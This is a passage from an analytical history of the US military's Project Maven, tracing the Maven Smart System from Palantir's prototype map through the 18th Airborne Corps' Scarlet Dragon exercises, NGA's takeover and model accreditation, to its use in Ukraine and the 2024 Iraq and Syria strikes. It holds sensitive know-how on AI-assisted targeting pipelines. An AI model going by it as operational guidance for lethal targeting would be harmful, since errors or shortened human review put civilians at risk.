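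Maven's dependence on particular people was harder to fix. Cukor had supervised acquisition officers in the Marine Corps before coming to the Pentagon, and Probasco's interviewees often credited his contracting strategy for the rapid experiments. He stopped running Maven in late 2021, around when the team finished its acquisition guide. Under the guide, the chief should meet vendors every week, but a successor would still need the experience to notice when a vendor was falling behind.

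NGA later had trouble holding vendors to their weekly deliveries because the contracts lacked requirements it could enforce, and better notes would not have solved that problem.

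## 2020 to 2024: an Army corps develops Maven Smart System through exercises

By 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had helped turn Maven Smart System (MSS) from a prototype into software that a headquarters could use in a war. It did most of this work in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The corps is a headquarters at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, that commands four Army divisions and sends troops abroad at very short notice. From October 2020 to October 2021, its soldiers in North Carolina used Maven's software to find practice targets for rockets and bombs.

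### From boxes on a video to dots on a map

Boxes on drone video help an analyst who is watching the screen, but an artillery officer needs coordinates. Cukor wanted a digital map that showed each detection as a white dot, which a user could click to get coordinates to aim at. The services already had many digital maps, and the decision to build another, with AI in it, was controversial within Cukor's own team, according to Bateman and Manson.

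Cukor first hoped to get this "Google Earth for war" from Google. When Google decided not to renew its contract in 2018, he called Aki Jain, an early Palantir engineer, and flew out to make his case. Manson told Hendrix that Palantir hesitated because it wanted to analyse the data and not just build a fancy interface. Cukor persuaded the company, and over about six months it built a pilot version of the map, competing with several others, some of which dropped out.

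The competition was quick, but it may not have been very open. Some people accused Cukor of favouring Palantir. He spent hours there on Friday nights, and Manson thinks he always expected the company to win. Cukor contests the accusation, and as far as Manson knows, nobody ever upheld it.

These dates put the first version of MSS in late 2018 or 2019, which agrees with a March 2026 description of the system as seven years in the making. The software was between one and two years old when the corps first used it to help fire at a target.

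### Cukor finds a corps

The Army had given Maven a military intelligence brigade as its main contact. That suited a project for analysing video, but Cukor wanted to get AI directly to the people who run operations, and he spent much of his effort getting around the intelligence organisations in between. Probasco writes that he found willing partners in General Erik Kurilla, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps, and Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, its fire support coordinator. (A fire support coordinator works out which artillery, aircraft or missiles should hit which targets.)

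Kurilla told his staff in 2020 that he wanted the first "AI-enabled Corps" in the Army, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. He judged the developers more by how efficiently the corps could find and hit targets than by whether they finished planned features on time, which left them free to drop ideas that did not work. O'Callaghan, an artillery officer who had first enlisted in the Navy, ran the development. He had taken the Army's space training and knew its contracting rules in detail.

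A field headquarters does not normally develop its own targeting software. Breaking Defense's *Army AI Gets Live Fire Test Next Week* (2021) called the initiative unusual because it came from the corps and not from the Army's leadership, and reported that the corps had approached Maven. In Probasco's account, Cukor was looking for a partner, but probably both sides were.

The new direction took some of the money the intelligence side had planned to spend on analysis, and Probasco's interviewees described tension between the two communities. It also changed the kind of images the algorithms had to analyze. Maven had begun with drones flying over places where the enemy could do little to stop them, but drones would be much more likely to be lost against China or Russia. Satellites are harder to shoot down or jam, and Maven began training models on satellite photos in 2020, as Kraus explains.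 Janes reported that Scarlet Dragon applied Maven's software to both ordinary and radar satellite images.

### Scarlet Dragon's first years

Scarlet Dragon started in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters, according to the Department of War. In the first live version, an algorithm searched commercial satellite images and picked out a tank in the open at Fort Bragg. Soldiers confirmed the detection, and the system passed the target to a Marine rocket launcher, which hit the tank.

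Accounts differ on the date and the target. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a decommissioned tank on a summer evening, while Army Times describes an inflatable tank in late 2020. C4ISRNET (2021), a defense technology news site, dates the first test fire to December 2020. The summer event may have been a rehearsal, and December is the safer date because C4ISRNET reported it within a year.

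| Exercise | Date | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| First | December 2020 | A rocket strike on a target that AI had found |
| Second | March 2021 | Tasks that involved several kinds of forces |
| Third | June 2021 | Twice as many units and platforms |
| Fourth | October 2021 | A search of 7,200 square kilometres between Virginia and Georgia |
| Sixth | January to February 2023 | Central Command as the main participant, and the Space Force |
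| Seventh | July to August 2023 (planned) | Indo-Pacific Command |

The corps planned to hold an exercise about every 90 days, and the first four came roughly 100 days apart. But the sixth began more than two years after the first, an average of about five months between exercises. By August 2024 the corps had completed at least ten, at much the same average pace. Part of the slowdown was probably due to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, when the corps sent troops to Europe within 48 hours. Smaller exercises without live fire filled some of the gaps.

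### One development cycle

Each cycle began with O'Callaghan setting out what he wanted the corps to be able to do by the next exercise. ECS, the main contractor, then gave the work to one or more companies. Soldiers tried the results in basic simulations, then in harder ones, and finally with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

Company engineers worked beside the soldiers throughout. At an exercise in June 2023, Probasco's team watched the engineers teach people to use the software and note which features frustrated them. Palantir's engineers also accompanied the corps on several deployments abroad.

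During ordinary use of the software, analysts' decisions to accept or reject detections were also used to improve the model, according to *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, written by a targeting officer at the corps. In a separate exercise called "1,000 Decisions an Hour", organisers strained the analysts with thousands of detections. The Army Research Laboratory and NGA then collected the results for use in later models.

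One cycle ended with the sixth Scarlet Dragon exercise, in which the corps and Central Command spent two weeks looking for mock enemy equipment in North Carolina and Nevada. An artillery brigade in the western United States fired live rounds using target data from the corps, and a B-52 bomber dropped live ordnance at Fort Bragg. Bad weather cancelled a parachute operation.

General Chris Donahue, who had succeeded Kurilla as commander, said afterwards that his corps had exceeded its expectations on 70 percent of its aims. On the other 30 percent, he said, "we either met the mark or we fail." DefenseScoop's *XVIII Airborne Corps, other units test their data prowess at Scarlet Dragon* (2023) gives no independent assessment of how well the technology performed, because the exercise was classified and the reporter could not see the technology.

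O'Callaghan said that an exercise without failures would have meant the corps was not being ambitious enough. His staff planned to work out why some things had failed and turn those failures into objectives for the next exercise, three to five months later. The improvements that worked went into the version of the software the corps used every day.

Major Adam Schinder, an outside Army observer, thought holding many events made each one less stressful. The corps could take on a small problem or just try something out without waiting a year for another chance.

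One of those small problems was the weather. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm had got worse as conditions changed. It still worked, but they knew it could do better, so they went to the developers, who quickly revised it to cope with a wider range of weather. The cause was probably a shortage of training images taken in such weather. (This may be the same episode as one in early 2022, when the models were poor at recognising tanks in the Ukrainian snow.)

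Probasco gives no accuracy figures for the algorithm before and after the change, and does not say how many days the work took. The case is still useful because the soldiers could talk to the people who had made the model, whereas in a conventional program their complaint might have become a requirement for some future version.

One soldier summed up the early view of AI for artillery as "This s--- don't work." With experience, soldiers learned to notice when an algorithm's accuracy dropped and to switch it off.

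### Getting data in and targets out

The corps's artillery staff had never had easy access to satellite images. Intelligence organisations collected and processed them first, and the Army had complained for years about how long that took. At the October 2021 exercise, the corps and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, tested the first way to download images directly from satellites, as Breaking Defense's *Army, NRO Pioneer Direct Sat Imagery Downlink In ‘Scarlet Dragon’* (2021) reported.

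Even when the staff had the data, they could not easily combine it. One system might list a missile launcher under a code and a military grid reference, while another recorded the same launcher as a radar return with a latitude and longitude. In a presentation that CSIS quotes, Stanley recalled that before MSS, getting from a detection to a strike involved eight or nine systems, and people moved the detections between them by hand.

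MSS deals with this by translating every feed into a shared data model, which Palantir calls an ontology. The model defines types of object, such as vehicles, units and weapons, and the facts the system stores about each, such as its position and when it was last seen. The radar return and the satellite detection can then be part of the same entry for a launcher.

A shared model also reduces the number of translations that engineers have to write. Connecting eight systems directly to one another takes 28 translations, one for each pair, but connecting them to a shared model takes eight. Adding a ninth system takes one more translation instead of eight more. This helps explain how the corps could keep adding other services' sensors, including some that nobody had planned for when Palantir designed the software.

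The same arrangement makes it easier to control who sees what. MSS can apply its rules on role and clearance to the shared data, so an American intelligence analyst and an allied officer can work from the same map but see different amounts of detail. Otherwise somebody would have to prepare a separate version for each ally.

Colonel Melissa Solsbury, the corps's chief data officer, complained in 2021 that brigade staff officers hoarded data and did not understand how it could be used when combined with other people's. Better software could not have solved this problem, because MSS can only translate data that people agree to share. The corps started a training effort, Project Ridgway, which sent some officers and sergeants through a six-week program with special operations forces.

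The corps also had to get targets out of MSS and into the systems that controlled the weapons, which MSS did not replace. Target Workbench, a part of MSS, puts the targets in order of priority and sends them to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, the software Army gunners already used. For aircraft, MSS can publish the target as a standard message on a military data link. People sometimes relayed the message to the aircraft. An Air Force sergeant quoted in the U.S. Army's *Data-centric exercise showcases joint capabilities, lethality* said his team received the Army's targets and passed them on.

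These links let a rocket crew take part without learning new software, but they also left the corps constrained by the older systems' limits. MSS could send data to another older program, which the services used to coordinate long-range strikes, but the corps did not use that program because it could not handle the larger flow of data.

Procedures changed more slowly than connections. O'Callaghan said in 2021 that planners traditionally looked 24, 48 and 72 hours ahead, and that AI was too fast for the military's aircraft scheduling cycle. Producing a target list faster does little good if the bomber's next tasking is not issued until the next day, and a corps cannot change that schedule on its own.

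### What took 743 minutes

The best-known result from Scarlet Dragon is a faster "digital target pass." Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, said at a conference in August 2024 that the pass had taken 743 minutes, more than 12 hours, in the first exercise and that the corps could now complete one in under a minute.

The phrase suggests that the corps timed how long the target data took to travel from the system that found the tank to the unit that would shoot at it. Army Times reported Cogbill's figures without saying when the timing started or ended, so they may or may not include taking the picture, confirming the detection and getting approval. The later figure, at least, probably covers little more than the data transfer, because it seems too short to include a careful decision to kill someone.

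Other results from the corps support this reading. At the sixth exercise, the Sensitive Target Approval and Review process took two hours, a time the corps was proud of. This is the extra scrutiny the military gives to strikes with high political risk or danger to civilians. If people need two hours for that review, cutting the data transfer from ten minutes to one hardly matters for such targets, though it could matter a great deal for a missile launcher that is about to drive away.

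The starting point also makes the improvement look larger, because the 743 minutes came from the corps's first attempt with an unfinished system. Soldiers with a radio could have directed fire onto a tank in the open much sooner. A fairer baseline would be the time the same staff needed to handle a target found by satellite without MSS. Young Bang, a senior Army acquisition official, said in 2022 that getting such a target checked and approved by people in different places used to take days and sometimes weeks. Compared with that, even 743 minutes might have been quick.

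Progress within the series seems to have been slow at first. In October 2021 Solsbury said that the corps had cut the time to move data from sensor to shooter by nearly 50 percent since the first event, but officials would not give the actual times. If she was measuring the same interval as Cogbill, the transfer still took more than six hours after four exercises and ten months, and most of the improvement must have come later. O'Callaghan had nevertheless called the AI "ready to fight tonight" in February 2021, two months after the 12-hour pass.

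### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco's comparison of the corps's cell of about 20 people with the 2003 cell of 2,000 also came from these exercises. She does not say how either cell's performance was measured or where the staff numbers come from. CSIS repeated the comparison in 2026 as the most striking public measure of what MSS had achieved, but added no new evidence.

The figure almost certainly rests on the corps's own data and judgement. The corps shared data from MSS with Probasco's team under a formal agreement that also included Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which had worked on the early platform. Such arrangements are often the only way for a researcher to see a classified program, but this one also means that no one without a stake in the result has publicly checked it.

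The comparison depends heavily on who counts as a member of the cell. A staff of 2,000 must have included many people who gathered and prepared intelligence for the few who chose targets. The corps's count of 20 presumably leaves out the NGA staff who maintain the models, the company engineers and everyone who labelled the training images. Some of the difference of 1,980 people may be work that is now done outside the cell.

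The corps's cell also had the easier job, because in an exercise the organisers know what they have hidden, nobody is shooting at the staff, and the enemy does not adapt overnight. The evidence would be better if the corps gave the same staff the same problem with and without MSS and published the error rates along with the times.

MSS very likely saved a good deal of labour. Manson found in 2023 and 2024 that people had been involved at six points in the corps's decision process. With MSS, computers were taking over at three of them, and a person was moving to a supervisory role at one. Removing half of the manual steps could plausibly let a much smaller team do the job, but it would not cut the team anywhere near a hundredfold unless part of that reduction came from the counting method.

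The corps's leaders wanted to raise the pace to 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be plenty of time to reject a rock that the software has mistaken for a tank, but it would be alarmingly short for deciding whether to strike a building.

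### How rare were the conditions?

Between June 2023 and February 2024, Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, officials from the intelligence office that ran Maven, and people from its contractors. They also attended the June 2023 exercise and checked news reports, contract records and company data. She concludes that MSS needed senior leaders to champion it, front-line leaders who understood operations, technology and contracting, flexible funding, developers with direct access to real users, and fairly mature technology.

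A study of one success cannot show that all of these were necessary, because some failed projects may have had them too. Probasco points out that earlier studies of rapid military projects in Iraq and Afghanistan produced much the same list, which gives it some support. Mature technology is the weakest entry, since Maven's models were unreliable for years, but the technology improved fast enough to keep the corps's users interested.

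None of the other conditions is unique to the corps, but few Pentagon projects are likely to have had all of them. Manson puts the Pentagon's other AI projects at 800, too many for any deputy secretary to champion personally. Any office may use research contracts like Maven's, but most still plan their budgets years ahead. Probasco recommends that the Pentagon fund experiments by operational units and change how it trains and promotes officers so that more of them learn contracting, which suggests that such units and officers are uncommon.

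The corps also kept O'Callaghan. He was running its AI work by early 2021 and was still its AI fires officer when he spoke at the launch of Probasco's study in August 2024, according to her research centre, CSET (2024). Military officers often change jobs every two or three years, and when a project loses its most knowledgeable user halfway through, the people working on it have to explain it again to someone new.

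Elsewhere in the Pentagon, GAO found in April 2025 that the services were duplicating efforts to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. It also found restrictive data rules and limited awareness of what others had learned from their experiments. One of Probasco's contacts complained that companies were tired of "innovation theater", in which officials paid for demonstrations without planning what to do if they succeeded.

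The corps's pace was closer to the best the Pentagon could manage in those years than to its average. The corps still took about two years to get the software from prototype to first live fire, and at least another ten months to get the data moving quickly. Cukor thought it would take twenty years to remake the US military around AI.

Officials at the 2023 exercise said that other headquarters could not simply buy what the corps had built and would have to adapt the approach to their own data and missions. Central Command was the first combatant command to take a leading part in Scarlet Dragon. Kurilla, who had taken charge there in 2022, already knew how to adapt the approach.

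## 2022 to 2024: transfer to permanent owners, testing and accreditation

While the 18th Airborne Corps was improving Maven Smart System (MSS), the Pentagon was arranging to transfer Maven from its founding team, the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, to permanent owners. The team was a temporary body inside a policy office. Such a team can move quickly while a deputy secretary backs it, but the next deputy secretary may have other priorities. Computer vision also requires continual spending on labelling images, retraining models and computing, which a permanent owner can include in its own budget every year.

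Early spending plans treated Maven as a short-term project that others would later take over. The fiscal 2020 budget sheet, the Department of Defense's *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team (AWCFT)*, gives the project $221 million for that year and only about $45 million for each of the next four. The following year's plan delayed the drop, with $252 million for fiscal 2022 and $120 million for fiscal 2023, presumably because the military services would by then be fielding the technology themselves, as Defense Daily explained. Maven changed hands in fiscal 2023, the year the second plan would have halved its funding, and this is probably not a coincidence.

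NGA was the natural owner for most of Maven. The agency had supplied companies with imagery for training since 2017 and had its own computer-vision projects. Mark Munsell, its deputy director for data and digital innovation, said most of Maven's lines of work involved imagery.

### From approval to handover

The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a committee of senior officers that decides which military needs justify a program, took the first formal step. It wrote a memorandum supporting Maven's transfer to a "mission owner", an organisation that would use the technology in its regular work. The Maven team gave the DoD Inspector General a copy in October 2021.

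Six months later, on 25 April 2022, NGA's director, Vice Admiral Robert Sharp, announced at a conference in Denver that his agency would take over the imagery work. The transfer included the labelled data, the algorithms, the means of testing them and "the platform", according to C4ISRNet (2022). Nobody has publicly explained the six-month gap, but the transfer depended on the fiscal 2023 budget request, so the memorandum may have had to wait for the next annual budget.

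NGA was due to take control on 1 October, the start of the fiscal year. Munsell told Federal News Network that the agency was using the time before then to work out how to move the contracts and to get staff and leaders in place. He promised "no pause" in Maven's work but said NGA might not always operate as Maven had.

In April it was unclear who would get the work on captured documents and other material that was not imagery. By October Margaret Palmieri, the deputy head of CDAO, was saying that her office would have it. CDAO also paid for the MSS licences, so one organisation now made the models that found a tank and another paid for the map on which the tank appeared. There was a reasonable case for this, because NGA's analysts know imagery and MSS does much else. But a headquarters that was unhappy with its results might now have to work out which of two offices to call. (The Pentagon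 ordered the oversight of MSS to move fully to CDAO in March 2026.)

### Two or three months lost to Congress

Congress did not pass a fiscal 2023 budget by 1 October, so it passed a continuing resolution, which DoD OIG's *Audit of the Impact of Continuing Resolutions on DoD Acquisition Programs* (2025) defines as temporary funding that keeps the government operating until final appropriations are approved. The resolution ran to 16 December 2022, held the Pentagon to the previous year's spending levels and generally stopped it from starting new modernisation efforts. Maven's money in that year's budget belonged to the undersecretary for intelligence and security, so NGA and CDAO had to wait for theirs.

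Palmieri said on 25 October that the continuing resolution was "really the one thing" preventing the whole transition (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). She added that NGA's teams were "ready to go" (Breaking Defense, *Continuing resolution the ‘one thing’ keeping CDAO from taking over*). NGA confirmed that its own timeline had slipped for the same reason.

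The agency's inspector general says the agency took control of Maven in December 2022, while C4ISRNet's *Geospatial-intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI* gives January 2023. Congress therefore delayed the transfer by two or three months. Such delays are a common problem, as 36 of the 74 acquisition programs that GAO surveyed reported that continuing resolutions had affected their schedules.

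The delay probably made little difference to the software's users, because Maven's old office still had its money and could keep the project running. That autumn Palantir also announced a one-year extension of its work with the Army Research Laboratory, worth up to $229 million, some of which would support Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon remains mum on Project Maven as transition is held up*.

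### Nine months of requirements

After taking control of Maven, NGA had to write down what the military needed from it and get the requirements council to agree before it could become a program of record. Because more than one service would use the software, the rules required a Software Initial Capabilities Document, which the council had to validate before Maven could enter the Pentagon's Software Acquisition Pathway. NGA announced the council's approval on 1 November 2023, and Maven became a program of record six days later.

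NGA said it had done the equivalent of more than two years' work in nine months, according to Defense Daily. This was the agency's own assessment, but it did keep to its schedule. Breaking Defense had reported in May 2023 that NGA expected the new status early in the fiscal year that began that October.

| Step | Dates | Length | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council's support to public announcement | October 2021 to April 2022 | About 6 months | Probably the annual budget cycle |
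| Announcement to planned handover | April to October 2022 | About 5 months | Start of the fiscal year; moving contracts and staff |
| Planned to actual handover | October 2022 to December 2022 or January 2023 | 2 to 3 months | Continuing resolution |
| Handover to program of record | To November 2023 | 10 to 11 months | Writing and approving requirements |

The process took about 25 months. Congress accounted for roughly a tenth of that time, and the Pentagon's planning and paperwork accounted for most of the rest.

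In May 2023 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who had succeeded Sharp, said that combatant commands were already using Maven routinely and that it had contributed to some of the country's most important operations.

The larger contracts came later. Rachel Martin, NGA's Maven director, said in Breaking Defense's *Now that Maven is a program of record, NGA looks at LLMs* (2023) that "big contracts" for labelling and computing infrastructure would come over the next year. She expected to ask for labelling proposals in the second quarter of 2024, but NGA was still preparing to launch that competition in September 2024. A permanent budget line made such a contract possible, but NGA did not award it until November 2025, two years after Maven became a program of record.

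### Permission to run on a network

The permanent owner of a piece of software decides who pays for it, but the software also needs accreditation, which determines where it may run. For ordinary software, the process is roughly as follows. The owner works out how much damage a breach would do and picks security controls to match, such as encryption, activity logs and limits on who can log in. Engineers build and document the controls, and an assessor tests them and lists the weaknesses. The official who answers for the risk then decides whether to accept what remains and, if so, signs an authorization to operate, often with conditions and an expiry date. The owner has to keep monitoring the system, and a big enough change can require another review.

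Software needs a separate approval for each classification level because it runs on a different network at each one. On an unclassified cloud, a program can call outside services and download its own updates. A Secret network is not connected to the internet, so people have to transfer each update, check it for malicious code and install it on equipment cleared for that level. They may also need to replace parts of the program that relied on outside services. A leak from the Secret network would do more harm, so the official responsible for it has good reason not to rely on a colleague's approval for the unclassified one.

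The 35 or more tools that showed NGA's detections in 2025 would have needed over 100 approvals if each had required a separate one on all three security domains. The real number must be lower, since many tools run on only one or two networks and officials can reuse each other's test results. Manson told Bateman that open-source feeds also need the right kind of authorization before they can enter MSS.

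The need for security checks was evident by June 2020, when the Pentagon's Inspector General reported that four defense components and two contractors had not consistently protected the data and technology in their AI projects. It is unclear from the public summary whether Maven was among those projects.

### Testing whether a model can find a tank

An authorization to operate shows that a program is secure enough for its network. The program's AI model could still mistake rocks for tanks, so it needs a separate test.

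Testers usually set aside labelled images that the model never saw in training. They run the model on these images and compare each box it draws with the box a person drew. A detection counts as correct if the label matches and the boxes overlap enough. A common rule divides the area that the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and requires a result of at least one half. The testers then calculate recall, the share of the real objects that the model found, and precision, the share of its detections that were correct. (Accounts of the 2017 field trial may disagree because they used different ones.)

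The model also gives each box a confidence score. If users show only high-scoring boxes, they see fewer false alarms but miss more real tanks, so both figures depend on the cut-off the testers choose.

The choice of test images matters just as much. Suppose a model finds 90 percent of missile launchers and wrongly flags one empty image in a thousand. On a test set of 500 images with a launcher and 500 without, it makes 450 correct detections and perhaps one false alarm. An analyst then uses the same model to search 100,000 satellite images, of which ten show a launcher. It finds nine of them and raises about 100 false alarms, so more than nine in ten of its detections are wrong. To be useful, the test set has to resemble the real search in how rare the targets are, and in terrain, weather and camera.

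Maven had a testing routine well before NGA took over. The Inspector General's 2022 evaluation describes developers and an integration team producing an improved algorithm every six months, at least under one contract, but the public version gives no test scores. The Pentagon exempted technical information about Maven from the Freedom of Information Act in 2018, so outsiders rely mostly on what officials and former team members disclose.

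### NGA's accreditation of models

On 30 August 2024, when the military had been using Maven's models in the field for nearly seven years, Whitworth announced a pilot program called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, or AGAIM. GEOINT is geospatial intelligence, the analysis of imagery and maps.

NGA says AGAIM examines how a program develops and tests its models, and how robust those procedures are. It covers generative AI as well as traditional computer vision, and NGA hopes that other defense organisations will adopt the same standards. The agency also created a course on responsible AI for people who write or use such models, and held pilot classes in April and May 2024. Everyone who takes the certification is asked to sign a pledge at the end.

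Whitworth justified the program by pointing to the risk of targeting mistakes. Forces must be able to distinguish combatants from civilians, and before a strike they need positive identification, or enough certainty that the target is what they think it is. A bad model could lead to "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation", he said in DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024).

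Less than nine months later, NGA had set its criteria for a "model card", a standard description of a model, and accredited its first two models. Whitworth (2025) announced in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that NGA Maven used one of them and that another part of the intelligence community had developed the other. Two models is not many, but the agency was writing the rules at the same time. The number of people using NGA Maven had more than doubled since January, so its spread did not depend on AGAIM.

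That may change if the program becomes compulsory. In the same speech Whitworth described another NGA system that lets troops train a new model in the field in hours or days instead of months. If accreditation took months, a unit would have to choose between using an unaccredited model and waiting. Approving a unit's procedures once and letting it train models under them might avoid this. Whitworth seems to have anticipated the problem, because he promised to make the process swift and "not like an onerous authority-to-operate".

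### The argument over caution

Whitworth had doubts about Maven when he took over NGA in June 2022, two months after Sharp's announcement. He suspected Maven's people were not careful enough about the principles of targeting, according to Manson's reporting. Kraus calls him a "pointed skeptic" who was fully convinced of the project's value within a few years. By November 2023 he was talking about expanding it. He thought Maven might help decide which satellites should photograph what, but said Congress "just wants us to be the best Maven for the targeting function".

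Some members of the Maven team were impatient with this sort of caution. One liked to say that people who could not build and test AI that performed well talked about AI ethics instead. He later explained that he feared AI that performed badly more than unethical AI, which is a good argument for testing. Another had seen American forces fire on their own side in 2011. He told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot and that the machine "can't be worse than a human".

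He may be right about that shot, but the early team had no figures on human error to support the wider claim. Biden appointees at CDAO reportedly held back some AI development because they worried about safety and reliability, but this had ended by 2025. Some of the work they held back may well have been useful, but the public accounts contain no example of a particular Maven tool that troops went without.

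How much testing a model needs depends partly on how people use its output. If an analyst examines every box, a poor model mostly wastes time. One officer told Manson that he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." At that speed, a wrong label is much more likely to get through, so more of the checking has to happen before anyone releases the model.

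Whether a model is good enough also depends on where the military uses it. Manson has heard the argument that in a war at sea, after civilian ships have had time to leave, the military could accept a model that detects a vessel without reliably identifying it. Using the same model in a city would be reckless. Whitworth's early doubts seem justified for software moving towards use in targeting on land, but they would be a weaker reason to keep it from an analyst who only wanted help searching old footage.

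### What held Maven up

Accreditation does not appear to have been the main source of delay for computer vision between 2022 and 2024. When Maven's models failed in the Ukrainian snow in early 2022, engineers retrained them overnight, two and a half years before AGAIM existed. Whitworth and Martin gave no example of a finished model waiting for approval. Manson describes a later attempt to put Maven's models on drones that find their own targets. She blames its troubles on late algorithms, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many different aircraft.

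The case is stronger for getting new software onto classified networks. CSIS reports that Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, said in 2026 that he could not easily switch on additional language models because integrating anything into those systems took so much work. But he was describing engineering as well as approvals, and the two are hard to separate from outside.

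The Pentagon's Inspector General had planned to review the transfer during 2023, but did not announce a joint evaluation with NGA's inspector general until September 2024. The two offices issued a classified report in February 2026. According to the summary in NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), NGA had made "significant progress" in bringing Maven into its work and fielding it, and had followed Pentagon policy, but had no formal process for deciding which AI capabilities to develop and maintain first.

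The inspectors recommended a written process with milestones, a plan for upkeep and a way for users to submit requests and have them ranked. The Pentagon Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (June 2026) included the report in a check on recommendations that were still open. In 2021 inspectors had told Maven's founders to write down how they managed contracts, and more than four years later the new owner still had no written way to set priorities. A command that needed a model for an unfamiliar missile launcher could therefore have waited a long time before there was one to accredit.

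## 2022 to 2024: first use in war, in Ukraine and the Middle East

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, seven months before NGA was due to take over Maven. US forces needed models for weather and targets that the developers had hardly prepared for. The military had already used early versions of Maven Smart System (MSS) to coordinate resources during the Covid pandemic and the evacuation of Kabul, but MSS was first used in war in Ukraine, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Eric Schmidt is helping build Ukraine's war machine* (2024), an extract from David Sanger's book *New Cold Wars*.

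### Desert algorithms and Russian tanks

European Command and the 18th Airborne Corps set up a targeting cell early in the invasion. The cell was probably part of the intelligence centre that Sanger calls "the pit", on an American base more than 1,600 kilometres west of Ukraine.

The map in MSS was useful before its algorithms were. Early in the war, an American official met a senior Ukrainian general on the Polish border and showed him MSS on a tablet in his car. The general was certain his troops had retaken a city, but the American intelligence suggested they had not. The general called one of his field commanders and learned that the Americans were right.

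The computer vision did much worse. Manson told The Wire China that the models could not recognise objects in snow and that their detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. They also could not tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, so the staff could not use them to assess battle damage. Any automatic count of Russia's remaining tanks would presumably have included wrecks.

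The same thing happened in the Philippines, where models that had become good enough in deserts dropped to 30 percent accuracy or lower against a mostly green background. A model learns to distinguish vehicles from the surroundings in its training images, so some of what it learns is specific to those surroundings. The remedy was to train on new labelled images, but images of Russian tanks in Ukraine in winter were scarce until Russia invaded.

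The Americans got the missing examples by collecting more satellite images of the long column of tanks on the road to Kyiv. They also called Microsoft, Amazon and other vendors to demand better algorithms. Manson says the vendors retrained the models overnight, but that the scores took time to recover. According to Kraus, by May the corps had resolved its early technical difficulties and was frequently passing Maven's findings to Ukraine. So although one round of retraining might take a night, it took about two months to get models that were useful in this war. A speaker at the August 2024 launch of Probasco's study said the software was changed 62 times in ten months in Europe, or about once every five days.

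### Points of interest

President Biden had ruled that the US should not directly target Russians, so the cell sent Ukraine "points of interest" rather than a list of targets. Each one usually had a time stamp, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location, and the Ukrainians decided whether to fire. Bateman and Manson describe these packages as falling just short of the legal definition of a target, but the staff still got into some trouble despite this precaution.

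On some days the corps passed on 70 points with Maven's help, and its one-day record was 267, or about one every five and a half minutes. Sometimes the Ukrainians acted to strike something within seconds of an American finding it. The points became more useful once Ukraine had HIMARS, American launchers that fire GPS-guided rockets.

These are counts of possible targets, not hits. The Ukrainians received a version of the software that did not rely on the most sensitive American intelligence. They also built a rough equivalent of their own from commercial satellite images, social media posts, drone video and the phone signals of careless Russian soldiers, so it is hard to say how many of their strikes depended on Maven.

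Sanger calls the results mixed. Field commanders told him that the picture never reached soldiers' phones and tablets in the trenches, although its designers had hoped it would. Russia also learned to interfere with the guidance of HIMARS rockets, which could then miss, limiting how much a better map could help. Still, Manson counts Ukraine as one of Maven's turning points, because supporters inside the Pentagon could now cite a real war as evidence that MSS was useful, even though the algorithms were not yet good enough.

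### Central Command and 7 October

General Erik Kurilla, who had made the 18th Airborne Corps the main developer of MSS, left to lead Central Command in April 2022, while the corps was still working on the models for Ukraine. The corps's deputy commander told Army Times that Kurilla introduced a way of running Central Command around shared data, including elements of Maven. Central Command also got its first chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, who discussed the post in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*.

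Central Command had practised in digital exercises for about a year, and had played a leading part in one of the Scarlet Dragon events, before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The war in Gaza followed, and Iranian-backed militias began attacking US forces in the region. "October 7th everything changed," Moore said in BNN Bloomberg's *US used AI to help find Middle East targets for airstrikes*. She described the move from exercises to operations as immediate and "pretty seamless".

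The claim is plausible, although Moore had good reason to present it that way. The command already had the software, the data connections and staff who knew how to use them. The slow part of adoption had happened over the previous 18 months, when there was less pressure to use the system in real operations.

### What Maven did in the February 2024 strikes

On the night of 2 February 2024 the US struck more than 85 targets at seven locations in Iraq and Syria in about 30 minutes, in retaliation for a drone attack in Jordan that had killed three American service members. Later that month Moore said that Central Command had used computer vision to find possible threats for these strikes, and also to locate rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. No US official had publicly connected Maven to particular American strikes before.

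Maven's first use in strikes came about five years after the founding memo if Ukrainian strikes count, or more than six years and nine months after it if only acknowledged American strikes do.

Moore said Maven helped people find possible targets but did not verify them or deploy weapons against them, and that people constantly checked its recommendations. In exercises in late 2023, the command had also tested a recommendation engine, software that proposed the order of attack and the best weapon for each target. Moore said such systems "frequently fell short" of humans. MSS can now rank weapons for a strike, so that shortfall may have been temporary.

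Her statement also doesn't specify how much the algorithms contributed to identifying each target. Computer vision can detect a rocket launcher in the open, but not weapons stored inside a house. Some of the targets that night were houses in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim where a militia kept weapons. Tawfeeq reported in *‘We hold the US responsible,’ says brother of Iraqi student killed* that, according to local officials and residents who spoke to CNN, the militia had taken over the houses several years earlier. American intelligence could well have known about them without Maven. Calling all of the strikes "AI-assisted" probably overstates the software's role in some of them.

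### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

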